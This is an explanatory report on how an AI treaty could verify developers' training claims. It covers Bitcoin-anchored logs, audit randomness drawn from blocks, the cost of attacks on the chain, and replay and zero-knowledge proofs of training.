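OpenTimestamps, a free service that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd launched in 2016, lets many users share one Bitcoin transaction. Its servers gather the users' hashes into a Merkle tree, write the root into the transaction and send each user the path from their hash to the block. Users can check that path against Bitcoin's block headers without trusting the servers, which could delay or lose a hash but could not backdate it.

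The date on an anchor is accurate to within a few hours, since miners write the timestamps themselves and Bitcoin's software accepts some error. It is only the latest date by which the anchored data could have been finished, because B could finish a dataset in January and anchor it in June.

The hash of a recent Bitcoin block can establish the earliest date a run could have started, because nobody could have known the hash before the block existed. Copying the hash into the opening record would show only that the record was made after the block. But if the rules make B derive its random initial weights from the hash, the entire run must come after the block. The run then lies between two dates that B cannot change, so a verifier can calculate the minimum rate of computation it required. To match Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, B's chips would have to sustain 4.9 × 10¹⁸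 operations per second. If B had declared too few chips to reach that rate, its claims about the number of chips and the amount of computation could not both be true.

An anchor, like any entry in a shared record, does not show that the data are genuine. It also does not show whose data they are, because anyone can anchor the hash of a file they have received, so B's signature has to be part of the record.

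### Many histories and one log

A more serious weakness is that B can anchor conflicting records for the same run. Before the run, B could anchor two opening records, one that lists a collection of medical files B has no right to use and one that omits it. Each would appear on the chain as 32 bytes that don't reveal the record's contents. With OpenTimestamps, even those bytes would not appear, only a root shared with thousands of strangers' records. If a regulator asks about medical data a year later, B can open the second record and not mention the first. B could prepare a hundred such records for a few dollars.

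This trick works best for descriptions, such as the list of sources or the planned compute. Alternative checkpoints take far more computation to produce. B must expect an auditor to recompute some of the intervals, so each false history that could pass an audit needs nearly as much real training as the true one.

Cryptographers use the term equivocation for showing different versions of a record to different parties. Tomescu and Devadas designed Catena to make equivocation as hard as spending the same bitcoins twice. Every Bitcoin payment spends the outputs of earlier payments, and the validity rule allows only one payment to spend each output. A Catena log begins with a "genesis transaction" that has a single spendable output. The first log entry spends that output, carries a hash and creates one new spendable output, which the next entry must spend. To show developer C one version of entry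 7 and developer D another, B would need both versions to spend the output of entry 6, and miners would accept only one of them.

Checking such a log is easy. A verifier downloads Bitcoin's block headers, which total a little under 80 megabytes by late 2026. B supplies each entry with its Merkle path, about 600 bytes in all. The verifier checks that the entry spends the previous one's output, carries a signature from the log's key and has enough confirmations. If the verifier skipped the first check, the log's keeper could put two contradictory statements into unrelated payments on the chain and show each verifier only one, as Tomescu and Devadas explain.

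The guarantee applies only to a single log with a known genesis transaction, so B could start ten logs and later name the one it prefers. To prevent this, the developers would have to register one genesis transaction each, perhaps in an annex to the treaty, and agree to treat any hash outside the registered log as not filed. They would also have to require each entry to be the hash of one complete record. Otherwise B could make an entry the Merkle root of two opening records and later reveal only one side of the tree. With the required format, opening an entry discloses every field, and a verifier who counts 361 entries for a run can demand 361 records.

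*Contour* (Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn, 2017) aims to stop a software company, or someone who has stolen its keys, from sending a doctored update to a single victim. The company collects the hashes of its programs in a Merkle tree and publishes the root in a payment from a known Bitcoin address. The payments need not form a chain. Instead, independent monitors fetch every payment from that address and ask for the programs behind each root. B could still publish two histories from one address, but the monitors would see both. Monitors must read whole blocks to be sure they miss nothing, which a government could easily do, though it would be awkward on a phone.

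A monitor that requests the data and gets no answer can detect that something is missing but not what. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn therefore add archivists, who copy the data as the company publishes it. Archivists of training runs would have to hold encrypted copies, because B will not share its weights with outsiders.

Because a Catena log is a single chain of spends, whoever holds its key can end the log by spending the last output in an ordinary payment. A thief could do this, and so could B, which might then blame a thief and ask to start a new log. Tomescu and Devadas note that Bitcoin allows outputs that can be spent only if several parties sign. If an inspectorate had to sign every entry together with B, B could not end the log alone, though the inspectorate could then delay B's filings. B can also withhold its newest entries from a verifier who relies on B to supply them. If entries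 were due at regular times, the verifier would notice when one was late.

### Letting a later block choose what to audit

An auditor can't repeat a 90-day run and will recompute only some of the 360 intervals. B must not know in advance which ones, and it may distrust an auditor who chooses them by hand. A randomness beacon would serve both sides better. Bonneau uses this term in *Bitcoin as a source of verifiable public randomness* for a source of random numbers that anyone can read after a set time and nobody can predict before then. Bitcoin produces such a number with every block.

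If B's last hash enters block N, the rules could use block N + 100, about 17 hours later, to select the intervals to audit. When that block appears, anyone can feed its hash and the run's number into a hash function and turn the output into a list of 20 intervals. Everyone who does this gets the same list.

B has to commit first because a developer who knew which 20 intervals would be checked could train honestly in those and invent the rest. B's chance of escaping detection then depends on how much it falsified. If 36 of the 360 intervals are false, a sample of 20 misses all of them 11.4 per cent of the time, and a sample of 40 about 1.1 per cent. A single false interval is much harder to catch, and escapes a sample of 20 about 94 per cent of the time.

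Deriving the list from B's own final hash would be simpler but unsafe, because B could keep changing the random number in its last record and rehashing until the list was harmless. Each attempt would have an 11.4 per cent chance of success, so B would need about nine on average. Mixing B's hash with the block hash would also be unsafe unless B has only one log. B could anchor fifty versions of its last record that differ only in the random number, wait for the block and reveal whichever version produced a convenient sample. B cannot vary the run's number, because the registry assigns it before training.

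Bonneau, Jeremy Clark and Steven Goldfeder showed in 2015 why a block hash is hard to predict. If miners must make about 2ᵈ attempts to find a block, anyone who could guess the result with a better chance than one in 2ᵈ would have a shortcut for mining. Each block therefore contains at least d bits of unpredictability, and a suitable function can extract about half as many nearly uniform bits. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) puts d at about 76, which gives 38 bits. It extracts these bits from the whole block header because the nonces alone show patterns that probably come from miners' habits.

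Miners cannot predict the hash, but they can reject it. A miner who finds block N + 100 sees the resulting list before anyone else and can throw the block away if the list is bad for B. Pierrot and Wesolowski (2017), in *Malleability of the blockchain's entropy*, calculated how much this helps. If a fraction a of the hash power works for B and a random block suits B with probability u, then B gets a suitable block with probability

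u / (1 − a(1 − u)).

A miner with a quarter of the hash power can turn a fair coin toss into a 57 per cent chance. In the audit example, the same miner can raise B's chance of escaping from 11.4 to 14.7 per cent by discarding 0.28 blocks on average. This costs less than one bitcoin at the present reward of 3.125 bitcoins a block. When a is one quarter, the strategy cannot raise B's chance by more than a third, however small u is. Auditing 23 intervals rather than 20 more than offsets the increase.

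A miner can do better by also trying to replace an unsuitable block that somebody else has found, which raises the chance of getting the desired coin toss result to about 60 per cent. Pierrot and Wesolowski put the chance at 74 per cent for a miner with a day's head start, which is possible because the miner knows in advance which block will decide the result.

Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder considered an attacker who bribes every miner, paying each for any block it discards. This attacker is certain to succeed, and the formula gives an expected cost of (1 − u)/u block rewards. For B's audit that is 7.7 rewards, or about 24 bitcoins, worth $2.4 million at $100,000 a coin. B would pay that to protect a run worth $100 million. But every miner would have to cooperate and stay silent, which Pierrot and Wesolowski consider unrealistic.

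Combining many blocks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Bitcoin Beacon* (Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman, 2016) proves that a miner who can afford to discard blocks forever can tilt any random bit taken from the chain by at least a twelfth of the miner's share of the hash power, whatever rule turns the blocks into a bit. A miner with a quarter of the hash power can therefore tilt the bit by at least about two percentage points. If the miner has less than half the hash power and a small enough budget, combining more blocks can make the tilt arbitrarily small, but the number of blocks needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the remaining tilt.

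A delay function addresses the cause instead. It takes a long time to compute even on the fastest computer, because each step needs the result of the last, but others can check the answer quickly. *Public randomness, blockchains, and delay functions* (Bonneau, 2017) gives an example that takes ten minutes to compute and one second to verify. If the list of intervals comes from the delayed output, a miner that waits to learn whether the list suits B before publishing its block risks losing the race. The delay has to be long even on the fastest hardware that B could build, so an audit that can wait should use a delay of hours rather than minutes.

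### What the developers borrow from Bitcoin

Anchoring protects the record with a different resource from the one a treaty would govern. B has 25 per cent of frontier compute but practically no power over Bitcoin. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, point out that miners now use chips that can only evaluate one hash function. These chips cannot train a model, and AI chips mine very slowly. A modern mining machine makes a few hundred trillion hash attempts a second, while a graphics chip makes a few billion. The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would mine about as fast as a single mining machine. A chain that developers mined on their own AI chips would lose this separation between the two resources.

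Control over Bitcoin mining is nevertheless concentrated. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their members' hash power and share the rewards, and the pool's operator usually chooses what goes into a block. Pierrot and Wesolowski reported in 2017 that the four leading pools each had between 13 and 27 per cent of the hash power. In late 2025, two pools found nearly half of all blocks: Foundry USA, with around 30 per cent, and AntPool, which belongs to the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain. If the United States and China signed a treaty, each would therefore have one of the two largest pools within reach of its courts. Members can move their machines to another pool within minutes, so an operator who attacked the chain could not count on keeping its share for the days that a deep reorganisation takes. An operator could more easily obey an order to leave out a rival's filings, but the other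 pools would still include them.

Some mining companies are moving into AI. Their chips are useless for it, but their land, cooling and grid connections are valuable. Core Scientific, a large American miner, has leased much of its capacity to the AI cloud company CoreWeave since 2024. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific in 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders refused. Bitfarms announced in November 2025 that it would wind down its Bitcoin mining over the following two years in favour of AI computing. Total hash power was still growing then, and it first passed 10²¹ attempts a second in the second half of 2025.

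This trend weakens the separation in two ways. First, a company that runs AI data centres and mines Bitcoin has an interest in both, even though each chip does only one job. Second, a miner that switches its electricity to AI leaves its mining machines idle, and a large stock of cheap idle machines would make an attack easier.

### What an attack on one record would cost

The waiting times in Nakamoto's analysis apply to an attacker with a minority of the hash power. The protection against an attacker who hires a majority is economic, and Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 2018 that it is expensive to maintain. Anyone may mine, so competition drives miners' total spending up until it roughly equals their rewards. An attacker who wants to match the honest miners for an hour must therefore spend about what they earn in an hour. The cost of an attack depends on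 the rate at which miners are paid, but a successful attacker gains a lump sum. To deter an attacker with ten times as much to gain, the system must pay miners ten times as much, all the time. In a signature scheme, by contrast, a slightly longer key makes forgery enormously harder while adding almost no computation for users.

At present, miners receive 3.125 new bitcoins a block, or 450 a day, plus fees. Suppose B hires twice the hash power of all honest miners and wants to remove an entry that lies z blocks deep. By the time the honest miners have added another z blocks, B has mined 2z and caught up. The table values B's 2z blocks at the current reward, without fees, and assumes a round price of $100,000 per bitcoin.

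| Age of the entry | Blocks B must mine | Cost in bitcoins | Cost at $100,000 a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 37.5 | $3.75 million |
| 1 day | 288 | 900 | $90 million |
| 1 week | 2,016 | 6,300 | $630 million |
| 30 days | 8,640 | 27,000 | $2.7 billion |

Altering one record could be worth a similar amount. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine of 3 per cent is $600 million. On these figures, an entry would need to be on the chain for about a week before removing it cost more than the fine. Six confirmations would be far too few, and the ten hours that suffice against an attacker with 35 per cent of the network's computing power would also be much too short.

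The table may overstate B's losses. B's branch earns rewards like any other, so if it wins, B owns all the new coins on it. If their price held, B would recover most of what it spent. Nakamoto expected an attack to ruin both the currency and the attacker, but according to Budish and colleagues, there is only weak evidence that such attacks lower a currency's price. Another deterrent they discuss is that Bitcoin's users could respond by switching to a different hash function. That would make the attacker's machines worthless, along with those of honest miners, but it would not deter an attacker that had only rented its machines.

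Budish and colleagues prove that once an attacker has half the resources, a longest-chain protocol cannot penalize it without also harming honest participants. Suppose two groups have equal hash power, and one builds a chain in secret, as if it had never heard from the other, then publishes it later. People who arrive afterwards see two chains and cannot tell which group hid its blocks. Any rule that punished the guilty group would therefore punish the innocent one if their roles were reversed.

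In other respects the table understates B's difficulties. It assumes that B can hire twice as many specialised machines as the rest of the world is using, but there is no market for hiring that many. In December 2017, when the network had far less hash power, Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn estimated that buying and powering a majority of it would cost about $2 billion. The attack would also be impossible to hide, because replacing a week of blocks would undo a week of payments worldwide. Bitcoin's users would very probably reject the new branch manually. Verifiers who had kept the old headers would still have good evidence, since each abandoned block took as much work as any other. The attack would gain B only a change to one line in a register, and B would have cheaper ways to cheat.

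B could deceive a single inspector who works at B's data centre and reaches the internet through B's network. B can block the real chain and supply a fake one, which it can mine slowly because no other miner is competing with it. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn put the cost of faking six confirmations this way at $8.3 million if the attacker takes a week. The inspector would then see a new block only every 1.4 days. Rejecting any chain with a gap longer than three hours would raise the attacker's cost to $91.8 million. The inspector would almost never reject the real chain under this rule, because a gap that long occurs about once in 66 million blocks. An even easier check would be to compare block headers with a colleague outside the building.

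Bitcoin's subsidy of new coins halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. It began at 50 bitcoins and will fall to about 1.56 in 2028. Unless the price or the fees rise to compensate, each block of depth will protect new records less than it does today. The parties to a treaty that relies on Bitcoin do not control the subsidy, the price or the fees.

### How long the hashes and signatures will last

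A verifier may need B's record decades from now, and the cryptography it relies on may not stay secure that long. Bitcoin uses SHA-256 for its hashes and elliptic curves for the signatures that authorise payments, and the effects of a failure would depend on which of the two failed.

Someone who learned to forge the signatures could spend the last output of B's log to add false entries or end the log. They could not change existing entries, because that would require redoing the proof of work. However, B could disown an older document by saying that anyone might have signed it. That claim fails if an anchor in the chain shows that B's signature existed in 2026, before forgery was possible, because only B could have made it then.

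The question became less remote on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, they do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies told the US government and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods.

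The statement does not mention Bitcoin, hash functions or any specific algorithm, so it does not establish that Bitcoin's signatures are weak. It gives indirect and only partial reassurance about SHA-256. One of the NIST post-quantum signature standards can use SHA-256 as a building block, but that standard mostly depends on properties other than the one that matters most for commitments.

That property is collision resistance, meaning that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. B chooses its own data, so if it could find collisions, it could prepare two datasets with one hash, commit to both and decide later which to reveal. A registered log would not help, because it would contain only one entry. Collisions discovered in 2040 would not undermine a commitment from 2026, however, because B would have needed both datasets when it anchored the hash. To cheat on an old commitment, B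 would have to find a new input that matches a hash already on the chain, which is much harder. Researchers have produced collisions for the widely used hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, but no practical attack that finds a new input matching an existing hash.

Switching to newer algorithms also carries risks. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported in July 2026 that its researchers, using the model Claude Mythos Preview, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and improved an attack on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. Still, a treaty that specified a single algorithm for thirty years would be unwise. B could hash each record with both SHA-256 and SHA-3, which has a different internal design, and anchor both hashes. A cheat would then have to find two different files whose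 hashes match under both functions.

Timestamps can also stay valid after their hash function is broken, if their owners renew them in time. While SHA-256 is still sound, B uses a newer function to hash the original files together with the old proof, and anchors the result. The new anchor shows that the old proof existed before anyone could have forged it. Renewal requires the original files, so B would have to keep all 290 terabytes of checkpoints for as long as anyone might question the run.

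## Checking that a recorded run happened as claimed

B's 361 hashes commit it to one account of its run, but they do not show that 90 days of training turned the initial weights into the final ones. Bitcoin's miners settle the equivalent question for payments themselves, by checking the signature and the earlier entries. This takes a tiny fraction of a second, requires nothing beyond the chain, and gives every miner the same answer. A newcomer can repeat the checks for every payment since 2009 on a home computer.

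Training claims have none of these advantages. The direct way to check B's run is to repeat it, which takes as much compute as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that did this routinely would need as much compute as all AI developers combined. The government would also need the weights and data that B keeps secret.

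Even then, two computers may get different results without any cheating, because chips round after each addition and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. If a machine kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100 when it added from left to right, but to 101 when it added the two small numbers first. A large training run contains more than 10²⁵ operations, and small differences can grow during the run. If miners accepted a claim only when they could reproduce its result exactly, honest miners could disagree about which blocks were valid, and the chain would split.

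### If miners had to judge training claims

Suppose the developers nevertheless ran their own chain and required miners to reject any block that contained a false training claim. Even if an hour-long check always gave the right answer, many miners would not wait for it, because nobody pays them to check other miners' blocks and waiting would delay their start on the next one. Some Bitcoin miners already build on new blocks before checking them, which caused temporary splits in the chain in July 2015.

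Zhou and colleagues calculated how much hash power an attacker needs against miners who behave this way. Let L again be the rate at which all miners together find blocks, and let T be the longest time a check takes. The chain is secure if the attacker's share of hash power is below both 1/(LT) and the network-delay limit, which is about 49.8 per cent for ten-minute blocks.

The second limit comes from an attack developer C could carry out. With 20 per cent of the hash power, C finds 1.2 blocks an hour on average. It publishes a block containing a false claim. The honest miners build on this block for an hour, discover that the claim is false, and discard the block and everything they built on it. In the meantime C has usually mined another false block from the same starting point, which it now publishes. Because C produces false blocks slightly faster than the others reject them, it has some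 chance of never running out, and if it does run out it can start again. The valid chain stops growing, so C can overtake it with a private branch that uses only a small fraction of C's hash power. Zhou and colleagues prove that this attack eventually removes an entry at any depth, but they do not estimate how long it takes.

The percentages below come from putting longer checking times into the formulas in their paper, with a block every ten minutes and a network delay of ten seconds. The paper is about ordinary blocks and does not contain these percentages. The chain is provably secure against an attacker whose share of the hash power is below the percentage shown.

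| Time to check a claim | Miners build first, check later | Miners check first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 49.8% | 38.0% |
| 1 hour | 16.7% | 13.9% |
| 6 hours | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 1 day | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Checking each block before building on it does not help. While miners check a block, they keep working on the previous one, so most of the blocks they find in that time duplicate a height the chain has already reached. A, B and C each exceed the limit when a check takes one hour, and so does E, the smallest developer, when it takes six.

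The model assumes that every check finishes within T, however many others are waiting. This is too favorable to the miners, because checks of training claims would compete for the same chips and form queues. The model also lets the attacker decide how long each check takes, up to T, which is too pessimistic because many false claims would fail early. It keeps the total hash power constant and takes the honest miners' policy as given, with no analysis of whether that policy is profitable.

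The developers could raise the limit by slowing the chain down. If a check takes a day and blocks arrive every twelve hours, 1/(LT) is 50 per cent. But the 58 further blocks that protect an entry against an attacker of A's size would take at least 29 days. If the check meant repeating B's whole run, it would take 90 days on the same number of chips. Blocks would then have to be 45 days apart to keep 1/(LT) at 50 per cent, and the 58 blocks would take about seven years.

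Slow checks therefore belong outside block validation. Miners would check only the developer's signature, its registered log and the format of the record. Others would examine the claim afterwards and file their signed verdict as a new entry. A false claim would stay on the chain with the evidence against it, and slow checks would not delay anyone's filing. However, mining would no longer settle whether a claim is valid, so the parties would need either an examiner they trust or a proof they can check themselves.

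### Replaying part of a run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats the developer as a "covert adversary", one that breaks a rule only if it can still appear to comply. A good chance of detection may be enough to deter such a developer, even if an examiner misses some lies. Shavit would require developers to keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. B's log already commits B to a transcript of this kind.

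The practice of replaying parts of a transcript comes from proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that the owner of a model could show that it had done the training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, V, repeats the training up to the next, and compares its own result, X, with the checkpoint W that the trainer recorded. Rounding makes a perfect match unlikely, so the verifier calculates

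2‖X − W‖ / (‖X − V‖ + ‖W − V‖).

In proof of learning, the verifier replays an interval of training and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones. It divides this by the average distance that the weights moved during the interval, and accepts the interval if the ratio is below an agreed tolerance. To save computation, it replays only some intervals, mainly those in which the weights moved furthest. Later researchers found ways to forge such proofs with little computation, and proof of learning is now used mainly as a component of other methods.

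One of these, the proof of training data developed by Choi and colleagues, is meant to show which data produced the weights, even if a cheat can use more compute than the original run did. The first part of the method restricts the trainer's choices. The initial weights and the order of the documents come from a seed, which the trainer calculates by hashing all the documents together with a 32-bit number of its choice. If B later removed the medical files from its list, the seed would change and the recorded checkpoints would no longer fit the new order. Being able to choose the number lets honest trainers run several experiments on the same data, but it also gives a cheat about four billion seeds to choose from. A developer with an anchored log could instead use the hash of the first Bitcoin block after its dataset commitment.

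The second part relies on an effect that Choi and colleagues found in language models. A model does better on documents it has just trained on than on similar documents that the trainer held back, and this advantage fades as training continues. If B used a batch between checkpoints 99 and 100, the advantage on that batch should peak at checkpoint 100. To look for the peaks, the verifier runs the model on 1 per cent of the documents, which takes about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in training.

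Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and on other models with up to a billion. When they faked checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the peaks were missing. The test also detected when the trainer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of an interval's data.

Secret additions are harder to find, because the verifier does not have the added documents and so cannot test the model on them. Replaying the interval exposes such additions. In one experiment, program code making up 5 per cent of an interval's data shifted the weights measurably. But the verifier has to choose the right interval, and Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few intervals would escape detection. B's medical files could easily be such an addition. The method is also unsuitable for reinforcement learning, where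 nobody can fix the data in advance. *OVIG* tested an attack designed to stay within each method's limits, and the attack got past proof of training data and proof of learning in at least one setting each.

Replaying even a sample of a run is expensive. If B's run cost $100 million, replaying 20 of its 360 intervals, or about 5.6 per cent of the run, would cost about $5.6 million. An examiner with 1,024 chips, a sixteenth of the number that trained Llama 3.1 405B, would need four days to replay each six-hour interval and 80 days for the sample.

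The examiner also sees B's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly proposes small clusters that both sides can physically secure. It lists building these clusters as work still to be done, along with developing tests for code and data designed to fool a partial replay.

### A referee for disputed results

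If a check tolerates rounding errors, a trainer may be able to cheat within that tolerance. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a tolerance by making different chips produce exactly the same bits. Its software fixes the order of additions wherever the order affects the result. If two trainers then run the same job and get different results, at least one of them is wrong.

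Suppose B and an inspector have both carried out interval 100, which covers about 278 steps of a 100,000-step run, and ended with different weights. A referee with little computing power can find the first step on which they disagree. Each side sends the referee the hashes of 20 checkpoints spread across the interval, and the first pair that differs narrows the dispute to about 14 steps. The two sides then repeat those steps and hash the weights after each one to identify the exact step.

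Repeating a single step of a large model is still a lot of work, so the referee narrows the dispute further. Each side lists the operations within the step, such as individual matrix multiplications, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the lists differ. If both sides agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee repeats that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

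The procedure from Arun and colleagues guarantees the right outcome if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them are lying, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's false result. Having a second trainer repeat everything at least doubles the computation, so in a treaty the procedure would make more sense for settling disputes over audited intervals than for whole runs. The referee still has to know the model's structure and data, so the procedure doesn't help B keep them secret.

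Exact repetition also slows training. A model with a billion parameters took 67 per cent longer to train on one type of Nvidia chip and 374 per cent longer on an older, smaller one. The software so far works only on a single chip and with 32-bit numbers, whereas large runs use thousands of chips and mostly numbers with fewer bits.

The referee could also be a program on a blockchain. Every participant would then repeat the disputed operation, but only after somebody had complained. This is about as close as re-execution can get to a validity rule. Arun and colleagues leave a blockchain referee for future work, partly because Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, has no built-in arithmetic for numbers with fractional parts.

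### A committee, with money at stake

*OVIG* describes a scheme in which a committee inspects random intervals of a provider's training. The model's owner publishes the initial model, the data and the training rules, and every committee member replays the chosen intervals on its own hardware. The scheme allows for rounding differences but measures them more carefully than proof of learning does. The members compare gradients, because a difference that is obvious in the gradients may be almost invisible in the weights.

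The permitted difference is set beforehand from honest training runs on varied hardware. In tests with ten types of chip, this limit wrongly rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps before any safety margin was added. With the limit tripled for safety, every attack tested failed, including one in which the attacker knew the rule and tried to stay just within it. Checking added 14.3 per cent to the total computation. But the training jobs were small, such as adjusting 25 million parameters of a four-billion-parameter language model. The data and rules were also public, which B would not accept.

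The committee's verdict is reliable only if most of its members are honest. If each of the five developers had one seat, A, B and C could together approve a false claim or reject a true one. *OVIG* leaves the choice of members to other protocols.

The provider also pays a deposit, which it forfeits if an interval fails. Let p be the chance that the audit catches a cheat, e the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest provider, and G the provider's gain from successful cheating. If the provider saves no training costs by cheating and receives no fee, honesty pays when the deposit exceeds

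(1 − p)G / (p − e).

Suppose B would gain $600 million, the size of the fine in the earlier example, and e is 0.5 per cent. If B falsifies 36 of its 360 intervals, an audit of 20 intervals has an 88.6 per cent chance of catching it, and a deposit of about $78 million is enough. If B falsifies only one interval, the chance of catching it, p, falls to 5.6 per cent, and the deposit would have to exceed $11 billion. Deposits can deter wholesale fabrication, but a developer that gains a great deal from one small change needs closer scrutiny than a 20-interval audit.

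### Proving a run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both the trusted committee and the loss of secrecy. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides existing systems by what they prove: that a model produced a certain output, that a trainer carried out each update correctly, or that training had a particular property. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start with proofs of updates, because some fine-tuning methods change only a small add-on to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme for such methods in which the proof fails if the trainer uses an unapproved document, skips an update, changes a setting or exceeds a quota for some kind of data.

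Extending these proofs to whole training runs has seemed hopeless because they take so much computing to produce. Arun and colleagues estimate that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the calculation it proves. For a model with 125 million parameters, proving one training step took about 15 minutes. Most systems also use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

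Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only random samples of the run and building the chips' rounding rules into the proof. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its initial weights and a private specification of every operation in a training step, including the order of additions. It also publishes any limits it promises to respect, such as a maximum number of operations. The auditor then chooses random documents from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that this step followed the specification, which links the commitments to a working program.

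During training, the developer hashes six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step and links the hashes into a chain. The auditor's own device hashes the traffic between the machines in the cluster, which provides an independent check against "phantom computations". Because the developer has removed all sources of random variation, repeating a step must reproduce both the arrays and the traffic. A weaker version replaces the auditor's device with the cluster's own network cards, which then have to be trustworthy.

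The auditor chooses a secret random seed before the run, commits to it, and reveals it only after signing the finished chain of hashes. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer must prove. The developer reloads the stored weights and repeats each chosen step on ordinary chips. A separate program then checks the chosen numbers against the hashes, recalculates them, and produces a proof that it did so.

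This program has to recalculate numbers one at a time because rounding prevents it from using a well-known shortcut. In exact arithmetic, a verifier can check that a matrix C is the product of A and B by picking a random vector r and testing whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices. Real chips round the two sides differently, so the test would reject honestly computed results.

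The last element is a running counter. Each proof carries the total number of operations so far:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ Fmax.

Here f(t) is the number of operations the specification implies for step t, and Fmax is the limit the developer promised. A developer whose declared steps exceeded the limit could not produce a valid proof.

A finished proof is about 200 kilobytes, and a laptop can verify it in milliseconds. If the developers ran their own chain, they could therefore require a valid proof before accepting an audit entry, without the delays that make slower checks impractical. Miners would still have to rely on the auditor's device for the traffic record.

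### How much the samples catch

If a fraction f of the numbers in an array is wrong and the auditor checks k of them at random, all the errors escape with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend 4,605 samples. If 1 per cent of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. This chance depends heavily on the fraction of numbers that are wrong, and rises to about 1 per cent if that fraction is one in a thousand. A typical array in Llama 3.1 405B has some 34 million numbers, and if just one were wrong, the sample would include it only about once in 7,300 attempts.

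The tiny probability also applies only to an array that the auditor checks, and the auditor first has to pick a false step. If 1 per cent of steps are false, a sample of 1,000 steps misses them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If one step out of 100,000 is false, the same sample has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore describe their scheme as "detection-grade".

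Checks on that scale are also expensive. By one estimate, proving one complete step of Llama 3.1 405B would occupy 1,024 chips for seven hours and cost about $14,000, so a thousand such proofs would cost $14 million. The audit plan from the same source is priced at $326,000, about a third of a per cent of a $100 million run, but it includes only ten complete steps, along with thousands of smaller checks.

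A lie about total compute is much easier to catch. Suppose D declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations but performs 3 × 10²⁵ by training on 3.3 times as much data. About 70 per cent of its steps would then use documents outside the committed dataset, and four random checks of the inputs would catch D more than 99 per cent of the time. If D left the extra steps out of its record, the auditor's device would register more exchanges between machines than the recorded steps would produce. If D trained a larger model than it declared, the committed weights would have the wrong dimensions. An audit of compute alone might therefore cost $15,000 to $25,000. It would not help find B's medical files if B had included them in the committed dataset under a false description.

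### What exists so far

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029. They have measured only part of the added cost. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips, making every step exactly repeatable slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, depending on the length of the text passages. They estimate that hashing would add 0.5 to 1.5 per cent with better software than they have now; the current version adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. The speed and price of the proofs are also estimates.

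The central component does not exist yet. In the backward half of a training step, the computer works out how to adjust the weights. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this half using the chips' own arithmetic on a language model with even a million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 400,000 times that size. The paper calls this its riskiest milestone and says failure would force a redesign of the protocol. The protocol also needs a device that can hash traffic at 400 gigabits a second and an agreed way to match that traffic to the numbers in the model.

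Hardware faults also complicate checking, because chips occasionally make errors that no one notices. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's might contain between 100 and 1,000 of these errors, and each would look like a false entry to an auditor who checked it. A developer could blame a deliberate change on faulty hardware, and nobody has a reliable test to tell the two apart.

The design covers only the initial training of "dense" models, which use all their weights for every piece of text. Many large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. A proof for these would also have to show that the model routed the text correctly. The design also omits reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of what the best models can do. In this kind of training, the model generates its own training examples, so the developer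 cannot commit to them beforehand and would have to prove how they were produced and scored.

The auditor's device records traffic between machines but not between chips inside the same machine, where large models exchange much of their data. Making that internal traffic exactly repeatable currently reduces its bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent, though custom software might recover the loss. Runs that span several data centres would need a device on every link between them, including links that belong to other companies or cross a border.

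## Detecting runs that were never recorded

Every check on a training claim starts from an entry in the record. If a developer files two runs but omits a third, both filed runs will pass, and an examiner will have no entry from which to replay the third.

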